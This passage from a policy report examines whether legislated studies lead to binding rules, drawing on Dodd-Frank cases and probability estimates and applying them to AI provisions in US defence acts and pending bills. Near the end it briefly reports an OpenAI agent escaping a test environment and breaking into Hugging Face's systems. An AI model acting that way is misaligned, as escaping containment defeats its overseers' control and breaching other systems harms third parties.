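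Agencies finished the studies sooner. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had completed 17 of its "more than 20" studies and reports by February 2013, according to its chairman's Senate testimony (Walter 2013, *Testimony on "Wall Street Reform"*). A review by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, *Dodd-Frank at 3* (2013), lists 103 finished studies and reports from all agencies. Many of these are annual reports or audits of an agency's accounts, so the list cannot show what share of the required studies were finished. According to the firm's review a year later, *Dodd-Frank at 4* (2014), agencies had released most of the required studies.

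Two of the studies came out within three days of each other in January 2011 but had very different results. One concerned the Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit. Congress had required regulators to adopt that rule within nine months of the study, but they adopted it in December 2013, more than two years late. The other study concerned brokers, and Congress had let the SEC decide whether to adopt a rule.

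### Advice from brokers

In 2010 an investment adviser had a fiduciary duty to clients, meaning a duty to put their interests first. A broker only had to recommend suitable products, which could include a fund that paid the broker a higher commission. Many customers did not know the difference. The House had passed a bill requiring the SEC to hold brokers to the fiduciary standard, while the Senate's bill ordered only a study. The final Act ordered a study within six months and permitted the SEC to write a rule afterwards.

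SEC staff delivered the study on the day it was due. They recommended a uniform fiduciary standard for brokers and advisers who gave personal advice to ordinary investors. Two of the five commissioners, both Republicans, objected that the staff had not shown that the existing rules harmed investors. The SEC asked the public for more data in 2013 and then did little for several years.

The Department of Labor acted first. In April 2016 it used a different law to impose a fiduciary standard on advice about retirement savings, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down in March 2018. A month later the SEC proposed its own rule, Regulation Best Interest, which it adopted in June 2019 by three votes to one. Brokers must now act in the customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, disclose conflicts of interest and, in some cases, eliminate them. The SEC discussed the 2011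 study at length but rejected its main recommendation, arguing that a fiduciary duty designed for advisers who charge a continuing fee did not suit brokers who are paid for each sale. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's rule in 2020.

*Broker standards: ordered July 2010; delivered January 2011; study-only, with power to act; final rule published July 2019; 9.0 years from order, 8.5 from delivery; traced, though the SEC rejected the main recommendation.*

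### Arbitration clauses

Many bank and credit card contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These clauses usually also bar class actions, in which many people sue together over losses too small to justify separate cases. Dodd-Frank told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to study the clauses and allowed it to restrict them only if its findings were consistent with the study. The study had more legal weight than most because the Bureau could not restrict the clauses without it.

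The Bureau published the study in March 2015. Three-quarters of the credit card customers it surveyed did not know whether their contract had an arbitration clause. Consumers rarely used arbitration, while class action settlements made about 32 million people a year eligible for some payment. Opponents of regulation cited the study's finding that customers who won their claims in arbitration received about $5,400 on average, while class members who were paid received about $32. But only 32 people in the sample had won such awards, so the comparison showed little about what most customers could expect.

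In July 2017 the Bureau issued a rule to stop companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. By then Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. The House voted to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act two weeks after the Bureau announced it. The Senate split 50–50 in October, and Vice President Pence broke the tie. President Trump signed the cancellation on 1 November, before the rule had applied to any contract.

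*Arbitration: ordered July 2010; delivered March 2015; study-only, with power to act; final rule July 2017, cancelled November 2017; 7.0 years from order, 2.4 from delivery; traced.*

That February, Congress had also cancelled a Dodd-Frank rule making oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to issue such a rule, so the SEC still had to replace it, and it adopted a new version in December 2020. The Bureau was allowed but not required to regulate arbitration, and it has not issued another arbitration rule.

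### Why legislators order studies

Scholars and officials offer four main explanations, and each implies a different pattern in the results.

| Motive | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| To learn | Rules follow when a study finds a problem, and lawmakers drop the idea when it does not |
| To compromise | Studies cover the disputed parts of laws that settle other matters, and rules come only if the dispute eases |
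| To delay | Due dates are distant, opponents of a rule favour the study, and nobody chases a late report |
| To avoid blame | Politicians order studies after scandals and lose interest when the news coverage ends |

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* gives the learning account, noting that a commission can assemble more expertise than Congress has itself. The do-not-e-mail registry fits this account well, because the idea was dropped after an unfavourable report. Tama instead concluded that commissions draw their influence mainly from being independent, prestigious and bipartisan, and only secondarily from specialised knowledge.

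The two Dodd-Frank cases favour the compromise account. Facts mattered in both, but the results changed with the balance of votes on the SEC and in Congress rather than with new evidence. The arbitration study had not changed between July 2017, when the Bureau relied on it, and three months later, when the Senate voted against the rule. The higher completion rate for ordered rules fits both the compromise account and the learning account.

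A wish to delay explains the genetic discrimination commission, which was set to start six years later, better than it explains the Dodd-Frank broker study. Congress allowed only six months for that study, and the long wait came afterwards, at the SEC. Opponents of a rule can welcome a prompt study as long as nobody has to act on it.

Blame avoidance is the motive with the best direct evidence, though most of that evidence comes from outside Congress. Using British data, Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the shadow of blame* found that ministers' decisions to appoint inquiries depended mainly on short-term concerns about blame, such as media coverage and the government's popularity. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, which covers Chile from 1990 to 2022, found that governments avoid appointing commissions when handing a question to experts looks riskier than handling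 it themselves.

Tama's figures contradict the second half of the prediction. Commissions set up after a scandal, often to relieve the pressure on a president, led to more reform than those meant to change policy. President Bush created the commission on Iraqi weapons intelligence largely to protect himself in an election year, then overruled his own officials to carry out its proposals. The blame account also fits most mandated studies of technology poorly, because few voters notice a reporting requirement deep inside a defence or spending act, so it can hardly protect anyone from their anger.

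## What the record predicts for the AI studies now under way

Congress has several AI studies in progress and more in draft. If past cases are all counted the same way, they give a rough idea of how likely such studies are to lead to rules.

### The count

Of the 53 cases that have a case line so far, 46 are studies that a legislature ordered or a committee requested. The count excludes the other seven because two are privacy reports that the FTC wrote without being asked and five are orders for a rule, a framework or guidance.

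A study that has not led to a rule counts as open, rather than as a failure, if it was delivered less than five years ago. The limit is five years because 17 of the 18 traced rules that came after delivery came within that time. The four open studies are those on AI computing resources, AI and jobs, and the use of AI against online harms, plus the British report on copyright. The two studies that were never delivered count as closed, since both are many years overdue.

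| Type of mandate | Cases | Still open | With a binding rule | Traced | Median years from order | Median years from delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study-only, Congress, on technology | 27 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Study-only, US states and UK | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Study-only, Dodd-Frank | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Requested study | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Response duty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
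| Linked rule | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Default trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 46 | 4 | 28 | 19 | | |

The medians cover only the cases that ended in a rule, so they don't describe the studies that are still waiting. Two of the requested studies have no firm request date, so the figure of 11 years is based on three cases. The national security commission on AI is missing from the delivery column because Congress enacted its advice before the final report.

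The count is generous in places, since it includes the arbitration rule that Congress cancelled before it applied to anyone, the Colorado law that loosened an earlier one, and laws that bind only government bodies.

### From a count to a probability

Six traced rules from 24 finished study-only cases is 25%. Raw fractions are unreliable when there are few cases, though. The default trigger has succeeded in one case out of one, and nobody should conclude that the next is certain to succeed. A standard correction, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, puts the chance of success in the next case at

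(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of finished cases and k the number of successes. It follows from assuming, before looking at any evidence, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Counting a traced rule as a success, it gives:

| Type of mandate | Traced rules (k) | Finished cases (n) | Estimate |
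|---|---|---|---|
| Study-only, Congress, on technology | 6 | 24 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Requested study | 3 | 5 | 4/7 = 57% |
| Response duty | 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Linked rule | 4 | 4 | 5/6 = 83% |
| Default trigger | 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 67% |

Only the first row has enough cases to rely on. Even there, on the same assumption, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 42%. Leaving out recent studies only when they have no rule also biases the figure slightly. The deepfake studies are the only recent case kept in that row, and dropping them raises the estimate to 28%.

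The estimate depends more on how one defines success. Two of the six traced rules, on bank records and on military AI, bind government bodies. Another two adjusted copyright law in favour of software users and schools. Only the electronic payments law and the broadband rules put new duties on the companies that supplied the technology, which is the kind of rule most people have in mind for AI. Counting only those two (k = 2) lowers the estimate to 3/26, or 12%.

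It also helps to split the 25% into steps. Of the 24 studies, 22 reached Congress. Eight of those 22, by a rough reading, clearly recommended a new law or regulation, and six of the eight led to one that adopted at least part of the advice:

22/24 × 8/22 × 6/8 = 92% × 36% × 75% = 25%

Most studies drop out at the second step, because their authors never ask for a rule.

### Correcting for a hand-picked sample

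Laplace's formula treats each case as a random draw from the same pool, but this hand-picked sample probably contains too many successes. The cases aren't independent either, since seven of the 24 come from two internet laws.

The 75% adoption figure is the most likely to be too high, because people remember recommendations that Congress took up. Tama's adoption rates for commissions that did not follow a disaster or scandal are lower, at 31% full and 17% partial. Using 31% instead of 75% cuts the overall chance from 25% to about 10%, and including partial adoption makes it 16%. If only a third of the resulting rules put duties on suppliers, as in the cases above, the chance of a rule that does so is 3% to 5%.

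That figure is probably too low, because Tama stopped counting after two years and several of the traced rules took longer. A reasonable estimate for an ordinary study-only mandate on a private technology is therefore 5% to 10%.

### AI studies in the fiscal 2026 defence act

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 orders its most ambitious study, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section in full. The secretary of defence had until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee of senior officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

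The committee has to forecast how such systems might develop, judge what adversaries might do with them, and write a strategy for the Pentagon's own use of them. The strategy must cover "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

The order is weak in practical ways. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and asked only that it meet every three months. Depending on when it started, it might meet three or four times before the report is due. By 30 June there was no public sign that it existed, although the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The one encouraging sign in the analysis is that Senator Jim Banks asked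 the defence secretary in March for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

Section 1533 is closer to an order for internal standards than to a study. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write a common framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon must use it to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a failure could do serious damage. Research systems are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems could fall outside the framework because few people use them.

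They also question the timetable, because developers release new frontier models many times a year. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 120 days to review how it buys advanced AI. That review was due months before the framework meant to guide such purchases.

The provision most likely to bind companies attracted less attention. Section 1513 orders a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI, covering risks such as insider threats and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement regulations "or take other similar action" so that the standards apply to contractors that develop or host AI. This is a linked rule that allows an alternative to regulation, much like the order on remote identification of drones. An analysis in Lawfare predicts that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. However, the Pentagon must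 also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and the defence secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritised speed.

Two neighbouring provisions will produce documents rather than rules for companies. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems and guidance from the National Security Agency on protecting AI from theft by foreign governments.

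### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The next defence bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 15 October the Senate's version had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Export controls on AI chips were still in dispute a month later, and Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to leave them out.

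The House bill contains both studies and direct orders on AI. Its study-only mandates would have the Pentagon track Chinese AI capabilities and assess the risk of espionage at military AI data centres. The Pentagon would also have to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, and update its directive on autonomous weapons within a year. The Senate committee's text on autonomous weapons is far more detailed.

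A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also extend the work on AGI by creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study AGI's national security implications and prepare for them. Like the steering committee, the initiative would advise the Pentagon on its own activities.

Outside the defence bill, Congress seems to have enacted little on AI in 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026), a selective list, included one enacted law, the Take It Down Act of 2025. Such a list could easily miss a study clause buried in a spending act.

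### Bills that would order evaluations

The bill that goes furthest is U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would work in this order:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy sets up a programme to test advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
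2. Developers must take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) if the department asks for them.
3. Nobody may release such a system without complying, and violators pay at least $1 million a day.
4. Within 360 days, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and updates it every year.
5. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

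The bill reverses the usual sequence, because the binding duty comes first and supplies the evidence for the study. Researchers have often lacked such evidence. NHTSA studied car electronics with crash databases that could not identify software faults, and the encryption study was due before the ban it examined took effect. But a developer that took part could still release a system that did badly in the tests, unless Congress later acted on the plan. The department could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to pass a law to approve it, so the 10²⁶ threshold might well remain after it stops being useful.

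The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. But a draft omnibus from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office also contains a mandatory evaluation programme.

The most prominent bills of 2026 would regulate developers directly. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would set requirements for frontier models, provide for voluntary federal testing and override state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced part of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require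 large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Others followed within days after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that month and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against a dangerous system (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

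All these bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. PYMNTS called a wide-ranging package from Lieu and Obernolte something of a placeholder until then.

### What each mandate could lead to

| Mandate | Type | Can the author regulate? | Whom a rule would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, AI futures committee | Study-only | Only the Pentagon and, through contracts, its suppliers | Pentagon |
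| Section 1533, model assessment | Direct order for internal standards | As above | Pentagon; suppliers indirectly |
| Section 1513, AI security | Linked rule, which lesser action could satisfy | Yes, through procurement rules | AI contractors |
| House 2027 bill, Chinese AI and data centre espionage | Study-only, not yet law | As for section 1535 | Nobody outside the Pentagon, most likely |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Direct duty, with a study repeated every year | Can run the tests; permanent rules would need Congress | Developers of the largest models |

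No study already required by law examines whether Congress should regulate private AI developers in general, so the recommendation step is the main obstacle. The estimates below use the three steps from the past cases, adjusted by judgement, and allow five years after a study is delivered for a rule to follow.

| Study and possible rule | Delivered | Recommends the duty | Duty adopted | Product |
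|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535: rule on developers generally | 85% | 10% | 25% | 2% |
| Section 1533: rule on developers generally | 85% | 2% | 25% | Under 1% |
| Section 1513: regulation on Pentagon contractors | 85% | Already ordered | 65% | 55% |
| A new study-only mandate on private AI, if Congress orders one in 2027 | 90% | 35% | 25% | 8% |

The chance of delivery for section 1535 is a little below the historical 92% because the committee has no staff of its own and may delegate the work. The chance of a recommendation is a guess based on the remit, which deals almost entirely with the Pentagon. Doubling it would still leave the combined chance at about 4%. The 25% for adoption is below Tama's figure because Congress has not yet agreed on a general AI law.

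If the committee's report did lead to a rule, the median waits would put that rule in 2029, whether counted as 2.3 years from a report in January 2027 or 4.0 years from the order. The 4.4-year median for linked rules would put the contractor rules in spring 2030. The Pentagon could move faster, since it changes its contract terms more easily than the FAA rewrites flight rules. At the median, a study of private AI ordered in 2027 would lead to a rule in 2031.

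The chance of a federal safety rule on the largest developers is much higher than 2%, because Congress could also pass a bill that imposes duties directly. A fair estimate is about 60% by the end of 2029, with 2028 the most likely year. This estimate is a judgement about such bills and is not based on the case count. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were preparing one with John Thune. Cruz had opposed earlier AI bills, and Thune, as majority leader, decides what the Senate votes on.

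### Why the past may mislead

AI is advancing faster than the technology in almost any earlier case. The software commission's draft was still usable when Congress enacted it 2.4 years after the report, but a report on AGI written in January 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029. The steering committee will exist for eleven months after its report is due and could revise it, though Congress has not ordered it to.

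Rapid progress also produces incidents, and Tama found that commissions set up after a disaster or scandal had 56% of their main recommendations fully adopted. If that rate applied to a new AI study, the 8% would rise to about 18%. But an incident can lead lawmakers to skip the study, as the sponsors of the kill switch bill did two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

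Public pressure is stronger now than it was for any study in the count, except possibly the fetal research report. In July more than 1,100 researchers and executives from leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes OpenAI lobbying Congress to act. McDaniel (2026) reported in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might not do it quickly.

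The executive branch has already acted on AI without a study. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models from the public. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month, and in July it was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models. Presidents can reverse such measures as quickly as they make them, so the measures may reduce the pressure for a statute without replacing one.

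State laws, however, make national AI rules more likely. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the largest developers, and companies that face several different laws often come to prefer a single national one. Food manufacturers did so after Vermont's labelling law, and the national rule followed in 2.4 years. Most of the study-only cases had no comparable pressure, so the historical rate may understate the chance of rules for AI.

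The effect depends on whether Congress overrides state AI laws and what it puts in their place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Congress also left an override out of the fiscal 2026 defence act, although President Trump supported one, according to MeriTalk. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 to press states to back down, and Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes objections from governors and from lawmakers in both parties. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress could try again in the 2027 defence act.

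The Obernolte–Trahan draft pairs its three-year override of state laws with federal duties that would bind developers at once. If the override came only with a study, developers would be free of those laws and have no new federal duties while the study went on, so they would have little reason to want it finished until the three years were nearly over.
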